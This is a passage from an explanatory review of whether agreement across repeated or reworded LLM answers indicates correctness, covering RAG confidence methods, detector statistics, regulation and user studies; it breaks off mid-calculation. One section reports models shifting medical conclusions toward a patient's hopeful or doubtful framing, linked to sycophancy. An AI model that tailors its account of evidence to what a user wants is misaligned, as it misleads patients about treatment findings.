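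Semantic entropy also raises false alarms. In one example, LLaMA 2 gave the launch date of a British television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues try to detect *confabulations*, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets might name the right variant in one sample and a neighbouring variant in the next. This definition excludes systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from its training data, so they say that the method doesn't guarantee factual answers. Their tests still counted such errors against the method, which is why they regard 0.790 as a lower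 bound on how well it detects confabulations. A hospital would care more about the 0.790 itself, since a wrong dose does the same harm whatever caused it.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes low-entropy answers as more trustworthy and the method as ready for clinical use as a safety gate, alongside other safeguards. Such a gate could stop the answer that scored 0.80, which was probably right, and would let through ten identical answers of "daily".

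The *Nature* experiments also provide little evidence about RAG. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that came with some of the questions because the models made too few errors to study when given the passages.

### CQC-RAG: rewording the question

Sampling from a RAG system many times with the same documents tests only the generator. If the top-ranked passage is misleading, it is in the input for every sample. Newer methods therefore change the question or the documents between answers, which should make the errors more independent.

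Sun, Liu and Shao (2026) hypothesize in *CQC-RAG* that when a question is reworded, a right answer keeps its support, while an answer based on a misleading passage loses support. Their system writes four rewordings of each question and retrieves one pool of documents for all five versions. It ranks the pool again for each version and gives the top passages to the generator, Qwen3-8B, which must copy out a supporting sentence and then answer from that sentence alone.

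This produces up to five different answers. A second model, Mistral-7B, then judges every answer with its evidence against all five wordings, giving each combination a probability of being valid. If $\mu$ is the mean of an answer's five probabilities and $\text{Var}$ their variance, the answer's score is

$$S = \mu - 0.5\,\mu \cdot \text{Var}$$

and the answer with the highest score wins. An answer that gets 0.8 under every wording scores 0.80. One that gets 1 under four wordings and 0 under the fifth has the same mean but scores about 0.74. The penalty for instability is always less than 0.1, so the mean does most of the work. What the formula rewards is steady approval from the judge, which is not quite the same as the generator repeating itself.

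The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent for CQC-RAG and four alternatives with the same generator. Self-Certainty samples several answers and picks the one the model was most confident in. DMQR-RAG also rewords the question, but it combines all the documents and answers once. SPARC-RAG runs several rounds of searching and checking.

| Method | TriviaQA | PopQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
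| Plain RAG | 49.2 | 40.7 | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| Self-Certainty | 51.1 | 42.0 | 9.4 | 52.2 |
| DMQR-RAG | 54.9 | 46.5 | 23.5 | 54.7 |
| SPARC-RAG | 36.7 | 30.4 | 30.5 | 42.2 |
| CQC-RAG | 59.7 | 46.9 | 32.6 | 52.5 |

CQC-RAG came first on three of the four datasets. Sun and colleagues emphasise its nine-point lead over DMQR-RAG on MuSiQue, but it beat SPARC-RAG, the strongest alternative there, by only two points. The plain system's score on HotpotQA is also strangely low compared with Self-Certainty's, given that both used the same model.

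Much of the improvement came from the requirement to copy out evidence before answering, rather than from agreement. When Sun and colleagues removed that requirement, accuracy fell by 15.9 points on TriviaQA and 8.6 on MuSiQue. Accuracy fell by only 0.8 and 1.5 points when they kept it but judged each answer only against the wording that produced it.

A fairer test of the hypothesis keeps the candidate answers the same and changes only how the system chooses between them. In that test, majority voting scored 58.2% on TriviaQA and 27.0% on MuSiQue, compared with 60.4% and 32.9% for the stability score. Judging each answer against its own wording scored 26.8% on MuSiQue, a loss of 6.1 points, compared with 1.5 in the other single-wording test. The paper describes these two single-wording tests in nearly the same terms, so it is hard to say how much the extra wordings contributed. Accuracy fell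 in both tests, which gives the hypothesis some support, but the answer chosen by the stability score on MuSiQue still failed to match the reference about two times out of three.

### R²C: disturbing the search itself

Some systems search several times, using what they find to decide what to look up next, so a bad early search can cause errors in every later step. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) presents a confidence score for these systems called Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning Consistency, or R²C.

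The system first answers the question normally. R²C then reruns the system ten times, making one change in each run. At a randomly chosen step, it may reword the search query or tell the model to treat the documents found so far as unhelpful and search again. Alternatively, it may ask the model at the end to check whether the documents support the answer and whether the answer addresses the question. The system then continues as usual. The confidence score is the share of the ten runs that end with the original answer, so seven matches give 0.7.

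Soudani and colleagues tested this on five systems and three datasets, with 500 questions from each. R²C's average AUROC was 0.82. The best alternative, asking the model whether its answer was true, scored 0.77, and ordinary self-consistency scored 0.74. Semantic entropy, the best-known detector, scored only 0.58 and did worse than guessing on one of the systems, ReAct. This result doesn't necessarily count against agreement, because simply counting the different meanings among the samples scored 0.68. Soudani and colleagues attribute semantic entropy's low score to the version they used, which relied too much on word probabilities.

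Four methods measure how often a system repeats its original answer. They differ in how much of the search they rerun, and so in how many different documents each score draws on.

| How the method produces new answers | Different documents per score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all the documents and redoes only the last step | 5.8 | 0.71 |
| Starts again from the beginning (self-consistency) | 15.4 | 0.74 |
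| Restarts from a random point in the reasoning | 16.4 | 0.77 |
| Disturbs queries, evidence or the final answer (R²C) | 24.7 | 0.82 |

Agreement was a better guide to correctness when the answer had stayed the same across more changes of document. The independence condition would predict this, but the methods also differ in other ways, and four data points are too few to be conclusive.

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, give an example of why changing the documents could help. They asked Gemma2-9B who sings a certain duet with Reba McEntire, giving it one passage at a time. It correctly named Linda Davis when given a passage about the song, but gave two different wrong answers when given two passages about an album of McEntire's duets. If all its samples had been based on one of those album passages, the model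 might well have repeated the same wrong name.

One alternative to agreement is to train a small model to predict whether a passage would lead the generator to a correct and supported answer, and to use the best passage's score as the system's confidence. On six sets of short-answer questions, this matched or beat methods based on repeated sampling, with less computation. Unlike agreement methods, it needs known answers for training, but where a hospital or bank has them, agreement may not be the best signal available.

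### A good ranking can still pass wrong answers

With a few exceptions, the detectors in these studies rank right answers above wrong ones more often than chance would. An AUROC of 0.82 means that a randomly chosen right answer outranks a randomly chosen wrong one about four times in five. It doesn't give the probability that a particular high-scoring answer is right, which also depends on how often the system is right overall.

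A detector with an AUROC of 0.82 could pass roughly 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a system answers 1,000 questions with 90% accuracy, 720 right answers and 30 wrong ones will pass, so 96% of the answers users see will be right. But Search-R1, one of the systems Soudani and colleagues tested, got only 16% of MuSiQue questions right. At that accuracy, the same detector would pass 128 right answers and 252 wrong ones per 1,000 questions, so about two-thirds of the answers users see would be wrong. Someone has to check a sample of answers against the truth to know which case applies.

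Even in the first case, where the filter cuts the error rate from 10% to 4%, it withholds 180 right answers along with 70 wrong ones. The 30 wrong answers that pass have agreement scores as high as many of the right ones, so a doctor who looks up a single dose can't tell from the score whether the answer she gets is wrong.

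## The case for consistency as a requirement in its own right

A bank or hospital may owe people consistent answers even if consistency is weak evidence that those answers are right. Two customers with the same kind of account who ask the same question have an equal claim to help, and a difference in phrasing doesn't justify treating them differently.

### What a bank owes two customers

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* gives the example of a customer service assistant. One customer asks "How do I close my savings account?" and another asks what steps to take to shut hers down. The assistant might tell the first to close the account in the bank's app and the second to bring identification to a branch. If both methods work, both answers are correct, but the second customer makes an unnecessary trip. Both answers would pass an accuracy test,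 so the difference would only show up if someone compared them.

The equal-treatment argument covers only customers whose relevant circumstances are the same. Customers in different situations need different answers. Someone with a joint account, for example, may need a second signature. Equal treatment also doesn't require identical wording.

The case for requiring consistency is stronger if phrasing depends on who is asking. People who learned English late or left school early may word a question differently from a lawyer. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two medical examples. Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) found that changes in tone, syntax and demographic details shifted models' treatment recommendations by 7% to 9% on average. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a version of GPT-4 with retrieval fully supported its answers with sources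 for only 30% of the public's questions, and did better on experts' questions. An average accuracy score can hide a pattern in which the people least able to recognise bad answers get the worst ones.

Consistency also makes a system predictable. If answers depend on phrasing, a borrower who doesn't like an answer about missed payments can reword her question until she gets a better one, while a borrower who accepts the first answer is worse off.

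Auditors have another reason to want consistency, because they can check only a few wordings and customers will use thousands. Let $a_1$ be a system's accuracy on the wordings an auditor checked, $a_2$ its accuracy on another set of wordings of the same questions, and $C$ the share of questions on which the two answers agree. If each question has one right answer, the system can be right under one wording and wrong under the other only where its answers differ. Therefore

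$$|a_1 - a_2| \le 1 - C$$

Suppose the auditor measures 95% accuracy on one wording of the questions. If 98% of the answers agree across the two wordings, accuracy on the unchecked wording is at least 93%. If only 78% agree, about the rate for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the guaranteed minimum falls to 73%. The auditor still has to check answers against the truth, but consistency lets her apply the result to wordings she didn't check.

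Liability raises similar problems. If a customer complains about bad instructions, a bank with a consistent assistant can reproduce the answer, correct it and contact everyone who asked the same question. If the answers vary with phrasing, the bank needs a record of the customer's exact words to reproduce the answer, and it may not know who else got the bad instructions. A customer who lost money could also point to better instructions the bank gave someone else the same day.

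None of these arguments guarantees that a consistent answer will be a good one, and requiring a single answer can make things worse. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* warns that enforcing agreement on open-ended questions may suppress legitimate alternatives. Little is lost if everyone is told the same way to close an account. But if patients ask whether to have an operation that good surgeons disagree about, a single fixed answer could leave out a view they ought to hear. The case for consistency is therefore strongest when there is one policy or one set of facts to report.

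### Hopeful patients and doubtful ones

Medical evidence is one such set of facts, and Yun and colleagues tested whether models report it the same way to patients with different expectations. They started from 368 Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of clinical trials on a medical question. A small model extracted the treatment and the condition from each review, and the researchers put them into templates with a positive and a negative version, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Other templates cover safety or cost, or include what a friend, a doctor or an AI system said about the treatment. Together with a smaller set in plain language, this produced 6,614 pairs of questions.

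Eight models answered the questions, including two built for medicine, as well as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. For both versions of a question, the model received the same trial abstracts, about five on average, which the experts behind the Cochrane review had selected. Differences in retrieval therefore couldn't affect the answers, so this tests generator consistency.

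An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labeled each answer by what it implied about a medical outcome, such as the share of patients whose fatigue improved. The possible labels were that the outcome was higher, lower or the same with the treatment compared to a placebo or standard care, or that the answer left this uncertain. Two answers agreed if they got the same label.

Some answers would have differed by chance anyway, so Yun and colleagues measured sampling consistency as a baseline by asking each positive question twice in exactly the same words. The table shows the percentage of answer pairs that disagreed, averaged over the eight models and calculated from the agreement rates in the paper.

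| Questions | Same positive wording twice | Positive and negative wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 24.6 | 27.6 | 3.0 |
| Four-message conversations | 21.6 | 29.3 | 7.7 |
| Both together | 23.8 | 28.0 | 4.2 |

The paper describes the disagreements as contradictory conclusions, but some are pairs in which one answer was labelled "higher" and the other "uncertain". The rate of outright contradiction, where one answer reports a benefit and the other harm, is at most 28.0% for opposite framings and probably lower.

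Negative framing reduced the odds of agreement by about 20%, a statistically significant effect. But most of the disagreement was present in the baseline. When a model got the same question and the same documents twice, its two answers implied different conclusions almost a quarter of the time. For anyone who thinks patients are owed the same answer, the baseline disagreement is a bigger problem than framing.

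Some of that disagreement may come from the judge. Yun and colleagues didn't systematically compare its verdicts with human ones, and on a harder test of reading medical evidence it was right 66.7% of the time. Random mistakes would add disagreement to both columns, so the models may have been more consistent than they appear in the table. According to the correction formula for LLM judges, they would also shrink the gap between the columns, so the real effect of framing could be larger than four points.

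The simulated patient became more insistent over the course of each conversation. She first asked how effective (or ineffective) the treatment was, then mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials. Next she asked the model to confirm that she should have (or avoid) the treatment. Finally she thanked it for its advice and said she would follow it, whatever the model had recommended. The effect of framing grew as the conversation went on for most of the models, but not for GPT-5.1. Yun and colleagues connect this to *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Another possible cause is that a reply to a thank-you message may not mention the trial results, which would leave the judge little to assess.

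Patients who wrote in plain language did no worse than those who used technical language. Framing raised disagreement by 3.6 points for plain questions and 4.6 for technical ones, a difference that was not significant. This is encouraging for equal treatment, but it applies only when both kinds of question are answered from the same documents. If the retriever searched with patients' own words, it could return different trials for plain and technical questions.

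Yun and colleagues measured consistency, not accuracy, so the results don't show whether hopeful or doubtful patients got the better answers. A simpler check, the average embedding similarity between paired answers, would not have caught the problem. It differed by no more than 0.03 between opposite framings and the baseline, even though opposite framings led to different conclusions more often.

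### Whether opposite framings are paraphrases

Yun and colleagues call their paired questions semantically equivalent, but this is truer of some pairs than others. "Does X work?" and "Does X not work?" aren't literally paraphrases, because they call for opposite answers. The two answers should still give the same information, though, and the judge compared what they implied about the trials, so this pair is a fair test.

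"Is X safe for Y?" and "Is X dangerous for Y?" are closer to a test of logical consistency, though "not entirely" might be a reasonable, cautious answer to both if a drug has rare but serious side effects. Another pair asks whether some studies show that a treatment is good for a condition, or that it is harmful. Both kinds of study can exist, because many drugs help patients and also have side effects, so correct answers to the two questions might cite different trials.

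The questions that mention a doctor are even more doubtful. If a patient's doctor says a treatment won't work for her, that is information about her case, since the doctor may have examined her. A model that takes this into account isn't treating identical patients differently. It should still describe the trials the same way, because the doctor's opinion doesn't change what the trials found.

The study's main result doesn't depend on these doubtful pairs. Agreement was below the baseline for every type of question, and furthest below it for "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?", which should be answered from the same trial evidence. The second question assumes that the treatment fails, but if the trials show otherwise, the patient needs to know.

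A hospital could require a system to report the evidence consistently, while letting its advice depend on what patients say about themselves.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design systems the Act classifies as high-risk to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it.

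"Consistently" here refers to the system's performance over time, not to whether two answers match. A system that stayed at 95% accuracy for years could meet this requirement even if its answer to a question sometimes changed with the wording. If its documents became outdated and its accuracy fell, it could fail the requirement even while giving every wording the same answer.

Another part of Article 15, which comes closer to information consistency, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those caused by interaction with people or other systems. A regulator might argue that a conclusion that changes when the wording changes is such an inconsistency, although the article doesn't mention rewording. Under either reading, consistency supplements accuracy and can't replace it.

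Many question-answering systems will fall outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes helping courts research and interpret the law, but an assistant that explains how to close a savings account would not normally count as high-risk. The requirements also don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, an amending law moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

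The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) treats being "valid and reliable" as the basis of trustworthy AI. It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A system that consistently tells every arthritis patient to take methotrexate daily isn't reliable in this sense, because it doesn't perform as required.

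### Consistently wrong or inconsistently wrong

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* acknowledges that its method of training models to give matching answers can produce consistent errors. The paper argues that consistent errors are still preferable to inconsistent ones, because inconsistency makes wrong outputs "more unpredictable and contradictory". But it also warns that consistent errors can look more authoritative, which is a reason to doubt this argument, and that greater consistency may lead users to rely on a system more.

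Suppose one system answers "daily" to all three wordings of the methotrexate question, while another answers "daily", "twice a week" and "every other day". Both systems give every patient a wrong answer, but the consistent one is easier for the hospital to deal with. If several patients have the same kind of overdose, a pharmacist may recognise the pattern, and the hospital can trace it to one document and correct it.

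Patients gain much less from the consistency. A patient who asks once gets one wrong schedule from either system, and the danger depends on which schedule it is. If she asks twice, she is better off with the inconsistent system, because conflicting answers would show her that something was wrong, while two answers of "daily" would reassure her.

The comparison also depends on the inconsistent system never being right. If it had answered "weekly" to two wordings of the question and "daily" to the third, making it consistent could lead it to give either answer every time. Answering "daily" every time would endanger patients who had been getting the right instructions.

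### What people do when answers conflict

Two user experiments tested whether people treat inconsistency as a warning. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. Participants then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking the model why its answer might be wrong. They changed their answer in only three of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight. Their reasons for gaining confidence included seeing ChatGPT repeat an answer, and their reasons for losing it included seeing the answer change. This supports the warning that consistent errors look authoritative, although the sample was small.

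The main experiment had 308 participants, all US adults. Each answered eight two-choice factual questions using responses from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and some came with an explanation, links to sources or both. The questions were hard enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered them correctly.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. The table compares how participants responded to wrong answers with the two kinds of explanation.

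| Response to a wrong answer | Consistent explanation | Inconsistent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta | 83.3% | 69.7% |
| Answered correctly | 16.7% | 30.3% |
| Rating of Theta's justification (out of 7) | 5.59 | 5.13 |

Inconsistency nearly doubled the share of correct answers, but about seven in ten participants still accepted a wrong answer from a self-contradictory response. Kim and colleagues didn't insert the contradictions, which occurred on only three questions, or assign them at random, and those questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Because no explanation for a correct answer was inconsistent, the experiment couldn't measure how often a contradiction would lead people to reject a correct answer.

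Contradictions inside one response also differ from disagreement between responses, which Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested in *One vs. Many*. They asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. After giving a first answer, participants read one, two or three AI-generated passages that named either the United Kingdom, which was correct, or Germany. Those with several passages saw them together, and the researchers had explained why there was more than one.

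Conflicting passages lowered participants' rating of the AI's abilities by 0.16 standard deviations and raised their score on comprehension questions by 0.13. Both effects are small. The comprehension gain appeared only after statistical adjustment for factors such as how many passages were correct, and it was significant for people who read two passages but not for those who read three.

The difference is clearer in participants' final answers. Of the 16 people who started with the right answer and then read two or three passages that all gave the wrong one, 15 abandoned their answer. When the passages conflicted but most were wrong, 11 of 16 did. Disagreement between passages seems to have protected some people from a mistake, although the groups are too small for a precise estimate.

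Conflicting passages also made people less willing to accept a correction. Among participants who started with the wrong answer, 25 of 26 switched to the right one when several passages all gave it, compared with 27 of 38 when the passages conflicted but most were right. The same caution could lead a doctor to reject a correct dose.

### Most users ask only once

Both experiments showed users the inconsistency, which ordinary systems rarely do. Lee and colleagues point out that most systems built on language models present a single result, which users accept whether or not it is correct. A patient who asks about methotrexate once and gets "daily" won't know that another wording would have produced "every other day", so the disagreement gives her no reason to doubt the answer.

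The results from Theta suggest that few people would check for inconsistency by asking a question again in different words, which takes more effort than clicking a link. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source, although each received four responses with links.

Suppose that one user in ten asks twice, always gets conflicting answers, and reacts as participants did to Theta's contradictions. Roughly calculated, the share of all users who accept a wrong answer would fall only from 83.3% to about 81.9%, so leaving a system inconsistent would protect few users.

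The same point weakens the argument that being consistently wrong is better for users. Users who ask only once don't experience the unpredictable and contradictory outputs that consistency is supposed to prevent. The remaining advantages go mainly to the organisation, which can more easily audit the system and trace and correct its errors. Patients benefit only if somebody checks the answers and finds the mistake.

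In some workplaces, two people look up the same information so that one can catch the other's mistake. A doctor might look up a dose before prescribing a drug, and a pharmacist might look it up again before dispensing it. If both use the same system but word the question differently, an inconsistent system may give them conflicting doses, which would prompt them to check a reference. If the system is consistently wrong, both will get the same wrong dose, and the second check will seem to confirm the first.

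## The case that agreement cannot certify an answer

The third position is that no amount of agreement can certify an answer, because some errors are systematic and recur when the question is repeated. People who hold it can still accept that agreement makes an answer more likely to be right. How much the objection matters depends on how common systematic errors are and whether they can be detected in another way.

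Most of the evidence comes from asking a model the same question repeatedly without retrieval, so it applies to RAG systems only if their errors behave similarly.

### Errors that survive fifteen repetitions

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, give a strict definition of a consistent error across repeated samples. The model first answers with random variation switched off, which gives an answer $r_0$. It then answers the same question $k$ more times with random variation on. The error is consistent if $r_0$ is wrong and

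$$r_1 \equiv r_2 \equiv \dots \equiv r_k \equiv r_0$$

where $\equiv$ means that two answers have the same meaning according to an entailment test. Every other error is inconsistent. Tan and colleagues drew 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature is the setting that controls randomness: at 0 the model always picks the most likely next word, and at 1 it picks words according to its own probabilities.

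Under this definition, an error is consistent only if all 15 samples agree, so the definition leaves out many errors that would look consistent to a user who asked three or four times. But a temperature of 0.5 makes a model repeat itself more than a temperature of 1 would, which raises the count of consistent errors.

They tested nine models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. An LLM judge marked the answers, and it disagreed with a human on only one of 300. They also removed refusals, so none of the consistent errors come from a model repeatedly saying it doesn't know.

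Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. This makes agreement a weaker safeguard as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 200 inconsistent and 50 consistent errors per 1,000 questions, and a larger one makes 50 of each. The larger model is more accurate, but checking for disagreement could catch 80% of the small model's errors and only half of the larger one's.

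Tan and colleagues don't know what causes the consistent errors, but suggest it could be widespread misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. The models are from 2024, but newer ones still make many consistent errors, as the finance results in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* showed.

### Detectors do worst on the consistent errors

Tan and colleagues then tested whether error detectors could find consistent errors. For each model, they made two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers. One set had only consistent errors and the other had only inconsistent errors, and both also included right answers. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

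| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors very well but did slightly worse than chance on consistent ones. Across all four models and both datasets, its scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 for consistent ones.

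The scores are low partly because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which all the samples agreed. Those errors are bound to have low entropy, while some right answers come with scattered samples and look less certain. The table's other detectors are more informative because they don't compare samples. A *probe* is a small network trained on labelled examples to recognise errors from the model's internal activations. Even the probe trained on SciQ itself fell from 0.92 to 0.79, which suggests that a consistent error resembles a right answer inside the model as well as in its output.

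A detector's overall AUROC depends on the mix of errors. If both tests use the same correct answers, the overall figure is the average of the two scores, weighted by how common each kind of error is. With scores of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on consistent ones, semantic entropy would score 0.80 overall if one error in five were consistent, and 0.67 if half were. A published average can therefore be fairly high even if the detector is useless against the errors that remain after repeated questioning. However, Farquhar and colleagues did not find that semantic entropy's score fell with model size, so the mix may not have changed much in their tests.

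Models often do not share consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Two studies looked for confident errors on questions that the model had already answered correctly. On these questions, the natural explanation for such an error, that the model never learned the right answer, is less likely to apply.

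In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly every time they asked it. They then put a short text before each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, two students, Alice and Bob, are preparing for a hard test. When the model now answered wrongly, they measured its certainty by the probability of the answer's first word, the gap in probability between that word and the next most likely word, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

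With all three measures, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the certainty threshold. These high-certainty errors also recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. On TriviaQA, the sets of questions on which Llama-3.1-8B made them under the two texts overlapped by 27% when certainty was measured by word probability, compared with less than 4% for randomly chosen errors. With semantic entropy, the figures were 17% and 3%. Models trained to follow instructions had high certainty more often when they were wrong. Gemma-2-27B's wrong answers were at least as certain as those of the 9-billion-parameter version.

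The prompts with the child and the two students are odd ways to introduce a trivia question, so *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) added more ordinary ones, such as an instruction to be clear and factually accurate. Human annotators confirmed that these seemed neutral. The paper counted a model as able to answer a question if it was right on all six attempts, one without random variation and five with it. Under the ordinary prompts, the three models got 4% to 11% of these questions wrong, and 9% to 43% of those errors came with high certainty. Multiplying the low ends and the high ends of these ranges puts high-certainty errors at between 0.3% and 5% of the questions that the models could answer.

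In one case, Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when the prompt included a few worked examples. When the prompt also included an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, the model answered "Arctic fox".

Repeated sampling can miss these errors. A user who repeated only the second prompt might get "Arctic fox" every time, but trying both prompts would show that the answers conflict. The studies suggest that varying the input can reveal errors that resampling does not, although they changed the text around the question rather than the question itself.

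### When near-unanimous answers are wrong half the time

The most direct test of whether agreement can certify an answer is to count how many high-agreement answers are wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used data from 53 students in a graduate computer science course, who asked models from the GPT-4.1 family each of their assigned questions 50 times at a temperature of 1. Half of the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and the rest from AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

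In 77% of the GPQA tests, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's replies agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those tests, compared with 52% of all GPQA tests, so selecting for high agreement barely helped. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent (82% average agreement, compared with 89% for GPT-4.1) but slightly more accurate.

The students wrote their own prompts, so an error that several of them found occurred under somewhat different wordings. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who tested GPT-4.1 got a wrong majority answer with at least 80% agreement. Of these results, this is the closest to a count of errors that persist across paraphrases. It may be too high, because only two or three students tested each question on average, they may have shared code, and a few of the answer keys look wrong.

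Ding also found that some of the agreement depended on the order of the options, which fifty repetitions in one order would not have revealed. When he shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini kept choosing the same content on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%.

The error rate among high-agreement answers varies a lot between models and prompts. It was 28% for GPT-4.1-mini when it wrote out its reasoning and 39% when it didn't. In a small check of 48 questions with ten replies each, it was 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7. GPQA is deliberately hard, and a system that answers easier questions should give fewer wrong answers with high agreement.

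If a model's most likely answer is wrong, more votes make the result worse. For example, if it picks the right option 30% of the time and one wrong option 60% of the time, a vote over 64 replies will almost always choose the wrong one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found that voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of GPQA problems for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a lot on a few problems.

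In the group of problems with the highest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%, while guessing would score 25%. Both models are small, and these problems were very hard for them. Llama did worse here than on the problems where its answers agreed least, and Bahuguna has no explanation for this.

He also looked at how strongly Qwen favoured each answer as it wrote it. Even in replies that disagreed with the majority, the odds of the chosen letter over the next most likely one were typically hundreds of millions to one. Across questions, such extreme odds were slightly more common for right answers. But among replies to the same question, they didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so they couldn't have improved the vote.

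### Why samples agree on a wrong answer

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data and distinguished two causes of agreement on wrong answers.

One cause of high agreement is a stable preference for one answer. If each reply has an independent 90% chance of giving wrong answer B, about 45 out of 50 replies will give B. Another cause is extra correlation, which makes replies in the same batch agree more than the model's general preference predicts. Suppose nearly all replies give B in half the batches and C in the other half. The model is then evenly split between B and C overall. Independent replies with that split would reach only a little over 50% agreement, so 90% agreement within each batch needs another explanation.

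To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues took each batch with a wrong majority answer and estimated the model's preferences on that question from the other batches. They then simulated independent replies with those preferences. Let $\alpha$ be the share of replies in a batch that give its most common answer. Their measure comes down to

$$\phi = \frac{\text{average } \alpha \text{ in simulated batches with a wrong majority}}{\text{average } \alpha \text{ in real batches with a wrong majority}}$$

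If $\phi$ is 1, stable preferences account for all the agreement. A lower value leaves some unexplained.

For the GPT-4.1 family, $\phi$ was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. Zhang and colleagues also collected new samples from five openly available models, with four batches of 32 replies per question. For these models, $\phi$ was between 1.00 and 1.06 in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. They attribute the small excess over 1 to noise from estimating preferences with only three batches.

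GPT-4.1's errors look correlated and the open models' errors do not, but this may reflect a difference in sampling. Each batch from GPT-4.1 came from a student using their own prompt, while the open models got one fixed prompt. If one student's wording favours B and another's favours C, the result looks like extra correlation even if replies to each prompt are independent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the model family from that of the sampling protocol. When they let preferences vary from batch to batch in the simulation, this more than accounted for the unexplained agreement on AIME. Testing GPT-4.1 with a fixed prompt would help settle the question.

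The open-model results suggest that repeating a fixed prompt measures little beyond the model's preference. Changing the prompt can show whether that preference depends on the wording. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of batches of GPT-4.1-mini replies that different students had collected on the same GPQA question. Even when at least 98% of the replies in one batch agreed, the other batch had a different most common answer 17% of the time.

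Agreement still has some value as evidence, and Zhang and colleagues call it "graded evidence of correctness, never certification". For the GPT-4.1 family, agreement ranked right majority answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.68 on GPQA and 0.74 to 0.85 on AIME. The lower scores on GPQA are what one would expect if wrong answers coincide more easily among four options than among a thousand. Accuracy in the group with the highest agreement was 42% to 83%, depending on the model and benchmark, or 1.2 to 3.6 times the accuracy of a single reply.

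### Why demanding more agreement can make answers less reliable

A hospital might respond by tightening the rule so that its system answers only if ten replies all agree. A simple model shows how this can go wrong.

Suppose that on 5% of questions the system always gives the same wrong answer. On the other 95%, each reply is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, and wrong replies are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. Each particular wrong answer then has a 2% chance. If the system answers only when $n$ replies agree, the accuracy of the answers it gives is

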